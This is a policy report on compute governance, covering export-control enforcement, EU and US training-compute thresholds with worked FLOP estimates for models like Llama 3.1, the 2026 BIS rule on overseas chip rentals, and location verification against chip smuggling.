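Export controls are the most technically mature measure in compute governance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can rate a chip from its datasheet, and manufacturers generally comply with the letter of the thresholds, even designing products to stay within them. It is harder to find out what happens to millions of chips after they leave the factory. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 for all export controls, from chips to aircraft parts, and for years it had one officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia.

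Several bills would strengthen enforcement. The BIS STRENGTH Act would add staff, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Another bill would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring a case. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but not the House, would pay people who report violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also protect them from dismissal and require BIS to open a formal investigation of credible reports within 60 days. Paying insiders makes sense where inspectors are scarce, since employees of a dealer or data centre may know things that BIS would take years to discover. But investigators would still have to follow up the reports.

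The policy also changes often, a weakness that more staff would not fix. In 2025 alone, the government published and abandoned a worldwide licensing system, stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, and then agreed to allow sales of a chip nearly seven times as powerful. Allies hesitate to impose costs on their own companies for a policy that the US may drop, and Chinese buyers have a strong reason to stock up while they can. A statute would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule or a letter to Nvidia, but the AI Overwatch Act guarantees its block on Blackwell-class sales for only 18 months.

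## Legal duties triggered by the amount of training compute

Compute thresholds impose legal duties on developers who use more than a set number of FLOP to train a model. The developer must report the model, test it or publish safety plans. These rules apply to how chips are used, whereas export controls restrict who can get them. Thresholds are already in force in the European Union and California, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

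Legislators want to identify the most capable models early, ideally before release. Capability tests require a finished model, and users often discover skills that the tests missed. A developer knows how much compute it will use much sooner, because it has to reserve and pay for chips months ahead. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute for these reasons, but only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. They argue that the precautions a developer must take should depend on tests of the model itself.

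### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider (a company or other body that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name) must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the Act, systemic risks are those that come with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

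A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text that includes the July 2026 amendments, still gives this figure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the presumption works. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind companies. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. It has to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so the notice can be due before the model exists. The notice includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and explains the method. A provider whose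 estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute, because any further training it does, even after release, adds to the same model's total.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none. Because the model is compared with the best models at the time, a provider whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a much better case in 2026 than in 2023. Rebuttal therefore partly corrects for an ageing threshold, but only for individual models.

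The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier when its training compute is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the model's size, data, compute, capabilities and number of users. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients. The amending law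 of July 2026 postponed many other parts of the Act but not the rules on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes.

### Which operations count

The total includes all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, from the first large training run to later fine-tuning. If the developer trains on text that another model produced, it must add the compute used to produce that text, unless the text is publicly available. This includes text the developer discards, so if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

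Safety tests and failed experiments that yielded only knowledge do not count toward a model's training compute total. The most important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the output of an existing one. The new model's total leaves out the compute used to train the existing model.

The EU total counts every operation equally, whether on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, unlike the export rules' TPP measure. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore doesn't lower a developer's total for the same number of operations, although its chips finish them in about half the time.

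### Estimating the compute of Llama 3.1 405B

Providers may use any method to estimate training compute that they believe is accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes two, and both can be applied to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 with unusually full technical details.

One method starts from the model's design. Language models process text in tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Total compute is therefore roughly six times the number of weights (also called parameters) times the number of training tokens. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens:

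6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies chip time by peak speed and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, and with the H100's peak of 989.5 trillion operations a second, the result is:

30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

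The second figure is 16% higher, within the permitted margin. Part of the difference probably comes from chips sitting idle after faults, since Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator, RTR, gives the lower figure. By either method, the model's training compute is about four times the EU threshold and well below 10^26 FLOP, the usual threshold in American laws.

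Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama, 45% more than the design method. The 30% that Sastry and colleagues assume would give 3.3 × 10^25. The choice doesn't change Llama's legal position, but it would matter for a model near the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

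The design formula can produce even larger errors because it fits only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. The correct calculation uses the smaller number and gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its 14.8 trillion training tokens, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all the weights gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

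### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most European companies adapt other people's models instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. A spokesperson told The Stack that the Commission wants to spare companies that make only small changes. A company that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes, unless the original model is in the upper tier. In that case, it must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic risk.

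A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to change the model without becoming its provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would be above the threshold. At the $5.60 per chip-hour assumed earlier, this computing would cost more than $60 million. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model as large as Llama, the rule is thus stricter for companies that don't know the original figure. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and expects few companies to reach it for now.

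### American laws at 10^26 FLOP

The American laws set the threshold ten times higher. Executive Order 14110 set it at 10^26 operations in 2023, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even the lower threshold. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. After the order was revoked in January 2025, the states took over regulation.

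| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Duties in force since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the fullest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

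California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill with the same compute threshold in 2024, partly because small specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. The law applies to developers that use, or intend to use, that much compute themselves, so it does not cover a company for lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model.

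The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced these spending tests with California's revenue test. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the 10^26 threshold.

A revenue test protects small companies, but it can also exempt a well-funded one. At $5.60 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $500 million, so a company below the revenue limit would spend over a year's revenue on one model. Few could do so without large investors, and those that could are not small in any sense that matters for safety. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train a model above the compute threshold while staying below the revenue limit.

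### How many models cross the line

Few models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in 2023. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30, from 12 developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The number of new models above each threshold also grows from year to year. By contrast, a relative threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year.

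The AI Act's drafters expected the threshold to be revised. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it an initial threshold that should change with the technology, and the Commission can amend it without a new law. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 with periodic reviews. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to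 cross the threshold within months.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4 from the presumption. That makes sense if the purpose is to supervise whichever models are most advanced at the time. But a threshold meant to catch models that can do a particular kind of harm should fall over time, because training a model with that capability takes less compute every year.

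### How much capability a FLOP buys

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months.

How fast efficiency is improving remains uncertain. In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it was improving about fourfold a year. The same year, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 6,930 times over the eleven years to 2023, or about 2.2 times a year. They found much smaller gains when they tested individual inventions on small models. Most of the overall gain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models,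 whose advantage over older designs grows with scale.

Continued for three years, these rates lead to very different results:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2 times | 9 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, middle | 2.8 times | 4 × 10^23 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^23 |
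| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 7 × 10^22 |

The calculation assumes that past rates continued and that one rate holds for models of every size, which Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt. Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to match a 2023 frontier model would be well below the EU's threshold. At the fastest, it would be below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

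*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) made the best-known early case against thresholds. Hooker, who then led a research laboratory at the language model developer Cohere, called them shortsighted and predicted that they would fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon's weights but used about a fifth of its compute, because Meta trained it on over four times as much text. Hooker proposed thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

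Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better algorithms help the developers with the most chips as well as smaller ones, so the largest developers will usually be the first to reach a new and dangerous capability. A compute threshold that covers the largest developers gives governments some warning before smaller developers catch up, but it imposes no duties on the smaller developers when they do.

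### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the EU and California totals, but a small amount can change a model greatly. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. That is about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3. During this training, an early version of R1 improved from 16% to over 70% on a difficult mathematics competition. The figures leave out failed experiments, and mathematics suits the method unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Still, a model could gain as much while remaining far below the threshold.

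Laws with compute thresholds do not count the compute used for inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it tries many times or reasons for longer. The paper also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold. Three reuse or extend existing models, and the fourth is to use more compute for inference. A regulator cannot easily add inference to the total, because the amount depends on how each user runs the model and grows for as long as anyone uses it.

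Distillation lets the developer of a small model benefit from compute that someone else paid for. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on examples generated by R1, and it scored 73% on the same competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the small model, the model scored 47%.

Distillation can also take very little compute. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an existing model on 1,000 examples of reasoning generated by a Google model. Training took about seven H100-hours and raised the model's score on competition mathematics from 27% to 50%. Letting the model reason for longer raised it to 57%. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the researchers would have needed roughly 150,000 times as much compute to become the model's provider. The result is weak evidence about dangerous skills, which may be harder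 to pass on than competition mathematics, but it shows that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model.

By 2026, the dispute was mainly about what should accompany a threshold. Ansari thinks thresholds are useful for a first selection but insufficient by themselves, which is close to what Heim and Koessler argued two years earlier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and proposes regulating companies instead of models, for example according to their spending on AI research. A company could not escape such a rule by splitting its compute between several models or moving it from training to inference, but a small developer that distils a frontier model would escape it, as it already escapes compute thresholds. The evidence supports Hooker's argument that a fixed threshold ages badly, but it does not give regulators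 a better signal before training starts.

### Self-reported figures and small developers

Compute thresholds are ready for use in that developers can calculate their training compute and the law requires some of them to do so. But regulators depend on what developers tell them. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the totals or find out whether a developer has left out a training run. Outsiders can estimate Llama's compute because Meta published the figures needed, which most leading developers no longer do. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, but checking a total against records from the chips is a separate and less mature measure.

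Thresholds pose little risk to personal privacy, since a notification contains only a compute figure and the method used to calculate it. The figure is commercially sensitive, but the Act requires the Commission to keep it confidential. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which gives it some discretion over which companies face the heavier duties. It must give reasons for a designation, and companies can challenge the decision in court.

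The burden on small developers depends mainly on the lower of the EU's two thresholds. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs about $52 million in computing at $5.60 per chip-hour, which keeps most small companies out of the upper tier. Training one with 10^23 FLOP costs about $520,000, which many start-ups can afford. The Commission first proposed 10^22 for the lower threshold, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. That would have included models that cost only about $52,000 to train. The Commission raised the figure after finding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups.

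Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from the copyright rules. They lose the exemption if the model falls into the upper tier. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers will cross both thresholds unless the Commission raises them.

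## Customer checks and the 2026 US rule on rented chips

A company that needs computing power can rent chips by the hour in someone else's data centre and use them over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. For several years, Chinese companies rented chips this way that American companies could not legally sell them. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for large rentals of this kind. To comply, chip sellers must find out who rents the chips from their buyers. Three years earlier, researchers had made a similar proposal, that cloud companies check their customers much as banks do.

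### How renting escaped the export controls

Export controls were written to cover shipments, but when a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, only data crosses a border. In guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS told companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

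The rules became less clear in October 2023, when BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. BIS did not explain whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Malaysian operator or the Chinese company renting it. Many operators assumed they could keep renting chips to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but operators could also earn money from Chinese customers by renting out chips that stayed where they were.

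In May 2025, BIS warned exporters to be suspicious of cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms, because the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Ordinary commercial rentals continued, however. In November 2026, shortly before the new rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If "business" means chips, an operator with 100,000 H100s could still have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers.

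### From bank rules to cloud rules

Banks must establish who their customers are and who owns them, and must report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The duties would apply only above a compute threshold high enough to exclude developers who are not working on frontier models, and the government would adjust the threshold over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over export controls, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot easily get a chip back after allowing its sale.

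*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and colleagues, proposed a larger role for cloud providers. They would protect models against theft, keep records, verify what customers report about their work and act against those who break the rules. The main weakness of compute thresholds is that regulators rely on developers' own totals. Verification would help because a cloud company's bill is separate evidence of how many chip-hours a developer used. That evidence is less independent when the provider also develops models, as Google and Microsoft do, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to supply it.

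In January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. The second, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, added requirements for AI. The draft rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect and verify their foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking.

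The draft seems never to have become a final rule. *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell 2025) still described the requirements as a draft at the end of January 2025. By then Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order could still have supported the identity checks.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows a good deal about a large customer without opening the customer's files. It has a contract and payment details, and it knows which chips the customer uses, how many, for how many hours and how they are connected. It also measures electricity use and network traffic, because it has to pay for the power, remove the heat and prevent network congestion.

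Heim, Egan and colleagues argue that providers can use such information to estimate how much compute a job used, based on chip-hours, and to judge from patterns of activity whether it was training or inference. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips draw nearly constant power for weeks and exchange data with one another in regular bursts, while little traffic leaves the cluster. Chips that run a finished model for the public work in much smaller groups. They receive requests from outside all the time, and their load rises and falls as users' activity changes over the day.

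A customer who knows about these patterns can disguise them, for instance by running pointless calculations to keep power use steady. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like inference, and then learns from their scores, which is training. Power and traffic also don't reveal what a model is for.

To learn that, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data. A hospital's account may contain patient records, and an AI developer's contains the methods and weights it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on. Customers who fear such inspection can buy confidential computing, which encrypts their work so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. A law requiring providers to inspect customers' work would therefore conflict with a product that many providers sell.

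Identity checks intrude less, but how much less depends on how large a rental has to be to trigger one. The 2024 draft would have applied to every foreign account, including that of a person renting a single small server to publish a website. A political dissident might have good reason to fear having their identity recorded this way. Checks that begin at several hundred AI chips cover almost nobody except companies.

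### A licence above 12 million TPP

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before companies could comment on it. They have until 19 January 2027 to do so. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual consultation. Most of the published analysis comes from law firms that advise the affected companies, and the firms disagree about what several passages mean.

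An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States in certain circumstances. The exporter must know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Those are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved. For H100s, the limit works out as:

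12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The duty therefore begins at 758 H100s (95 standard eight-chip servers) or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence.

A cluster of 758 H100s could do the following amount of training in 90 days, if it achieved 30% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers:

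758 × 90 × 24 = 1,637,280 chip-hours

1,637,280 × 1.07 × 10^18 = 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour used earlier, the 90 days would cost about $9 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same cluster 14 years, so a Chinese company cannot train a frontier model on a rental of this size.

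The same 758 chips could still repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in roughly five months and turn it into R1 in about eight more days. The limit also applies to capacity, not total use, so a company can stay below it and rent for years.

BIS tried to prevent operators from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper. It adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data to work as a unit. Facilities can count as linked even if they are connected only over the internet. But a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. Their facilities would not be linked in any obvious sense, and no operator would know that the company was renting from the others. The chips would exchange data too slowly to be a good way to train one large model, but they would suit inference or separate experiments.

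Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether an operator must also add up what it rents to different restricted customers. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 500 of its 2,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai and 300 to a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing. Each rental is below the 12 million TPP limit, but together they come to 12.7 million. If BIS adds them up, the operator needs a licence. A small cloud company with many Chinese customers could therefore cross the limit even if none of them is large.

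### What the seller must know and record

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, keep it and produce it on request. The checks must show whether restricted companies or people directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

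A seller that ships without a licence must also warn the buyer in writing that a later change of use may need one. National Law Review (2026) advises suppliers to check for such changes after delivery. The seller is formally responsible for keeping these records, but a data centre operator that wants more chips has to collect the facts first.

The inquiry goes beyond the data centre's direct customers. A customer in an unrestricted country is covered if it trains, helps train or provides a model for a restricted company. The company that sold the chips may therefore need to consider a Singapore start-up that rents them in Malaysia and supplies a finished model to a Chinese bank. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite existing contracts to make customers disclose what their own customers do.

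All this depends heavily on paperwork, because 758 H100s are easy to overlook. They would draw only about one megawatt before cooling, and in May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Ownership papers can also hide the real customer, since a Chinese company can rent through a reseller or through a firm whose real owner is hidden behind several others. An operator in Johor has fewer means of finding this out than an intelligence agency.

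### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant", though most of the law firms assume it means 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more favourable to Chinese companies than the presumption of denial that applies to chips they buy for their own data centres abroad.

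The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows to each user, provided they do nothing else. Any system that generates text, images or software does not qualify, and the supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction contradicts its binding text. The introduction lets operators continue serving recommender systems for 90 days and then requires a licence, while the binding text exempts them.

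The exclusion is also hard to enforce. Recommender systems are often trained on the same chips as language models, and a company that runs a video app may well want to build both. An operator can read the contract and monitor power use and network traffic, but it may not be able to tell what the chips are computing without inspecting the customer's code.

The rule also does not cover rentals inside the United States because, as *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes, a chip in a Virginia data centre has never left the country. A Chinese company could rent chips there without the licence it needs to rent them in Malaysia. The 2024 draft covered these American providers and their foreign customers. Its checks would not have banned such rentals, but they would have given the government a way to find out about them.

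### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers chips in these countries more likely to be diverted to forbidden buyers. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American investigators. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

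Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, do not need this licence, but the exporter must send BIS a monthly report that names the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for permission, while a Malaysian competitor must wait. The exemption does not cover rentals, so all operators, including American ones, need a licence for rentals above 12 million TPP.

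### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS has always been able to attach conditions to the use of an exported item, so a chip may be legal to export for one purpose and illegal for another. BIS reasons that an operator that starts renting an American chip to a Chinese company is putting it to a forbidden use. It counts this change as a transfer within the country, which needs its authorisation. In the rule, BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

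Critics can respond by citing BIS's own earlier guidance that such services fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to change that, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by 18 November. BIS's support for the bill counts against its claim that it already had this power, but does not settle the question, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have. WilmerHale also doubts that the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

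The agency's position is strongest for new shipments, where the exporter can still withhold the chip and a licence can set the terms of the sale. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company imported legally years ago. BIS is telling that company to get an American licence to continue a service in its own building, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

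BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. It now reads "for an entity" to cover any data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, and it encourages operators to report past violations. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments contestable. An operator who reports a past rental may be penalised for something BIS's guidance had seemed to allow.

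No court has ruled on this yet. Companies that depend on BIS for their next licence have reason not to sue it, so Congress may decide the question first. If the AI Overwatch Act's provisions on overseas rentals become law, part of the dispute will no longer matter.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. BIS still has to administer it, and in three months it must decide on existing rentals as well as new shipments to five countries.

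### Costs for smaller clouds and power over foreign data centres

It is too early to know what the rule will cost. At $5.60 per chip-hour, a small operator with 758 H100s in constant use would bring in about $37 million a year. If it fails to get its licence by February, it may have to give up that income while still paying for the chips and the building. Katten recommends that operators reserve the right to audit, suspend and drop customers, and that banks check for restricted tenants before they lend. A global cloud company already employs people for such work, but a local one may have to hire them, and its loans may become more expensive in the meantime.

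Operators also lose some commercial privacy because they have to give their suppliers information about their customer checks, and some suppliers have other interests in the same market. For example, a server maker could learn which of its buyers is serving a promising developer. BIS could reduce this risk by letting data centres send sensitive details directly to the agency or to an independent auditor, and giving the seller only confirmation that the checks were adequate.

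The rule gives Washington considerable power over data centres in other countries. An operator may need American permission to take on a customer, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. This applies even when the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for products with a small share of American parts. BIS can also tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence for specified items. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or add organisations to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

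BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips also risks violating American export law, so a data centre in Singapore that buys from Huawei to avoid US rules may still need to consider them.

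## Checking where chips are after they are sold

The rule on rented chips depends on data centre operators being honest about their customers, and on the chips still being in the data centre. BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

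Location verification means checking where a chip is after it is sold. An inspector can check in person, the owner can report the location, or the chip can reply to a signal, with the reply time showing the maximum distance it could be from the sender. The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location verification for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

### Inspection, declaration and timed signals

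An inspector who visits a data centre can read serial numbers, see whether the servers are running and ask where any missing ones went. No other method gives such direct evidence, but it shows only what was there on the day of the visit, and it is less reliable if the operator knows the date in advance and can move equipment around. BIS also has very few people to send. Video and mail-in inspections avoid the travel but give a dishonest owner more control over what the inspector sees.

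The cheapest method is declaration, in which the owner or exporter states where the chips are, on a form or through inventory software. However, the person making the statement may be the smuggler. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destination. Declarations still help investigators, who can compare them with other records and prosecute people for false ones.

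Timed signals, also called ping-based or delay-based verification, can be used to check a chip's location without visiting the site or relying on the owner's word. El Español, drawing on an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, compares this method to Apple's Find My. The comparison is only partly useful because the holder of a smuggled chip, unlike the owner of a lost phone, doesn't want it to be found.

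That difference rules out some simpler electronic methods. Someone holding a chip can feed false signals to a satellite receiver or route the chip's internet traffic through another country. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law journal article that proposes a revised version of the bill before Congress, therefore separates methods that measure delay from those that rely on the owner's reports or the layout of the network.

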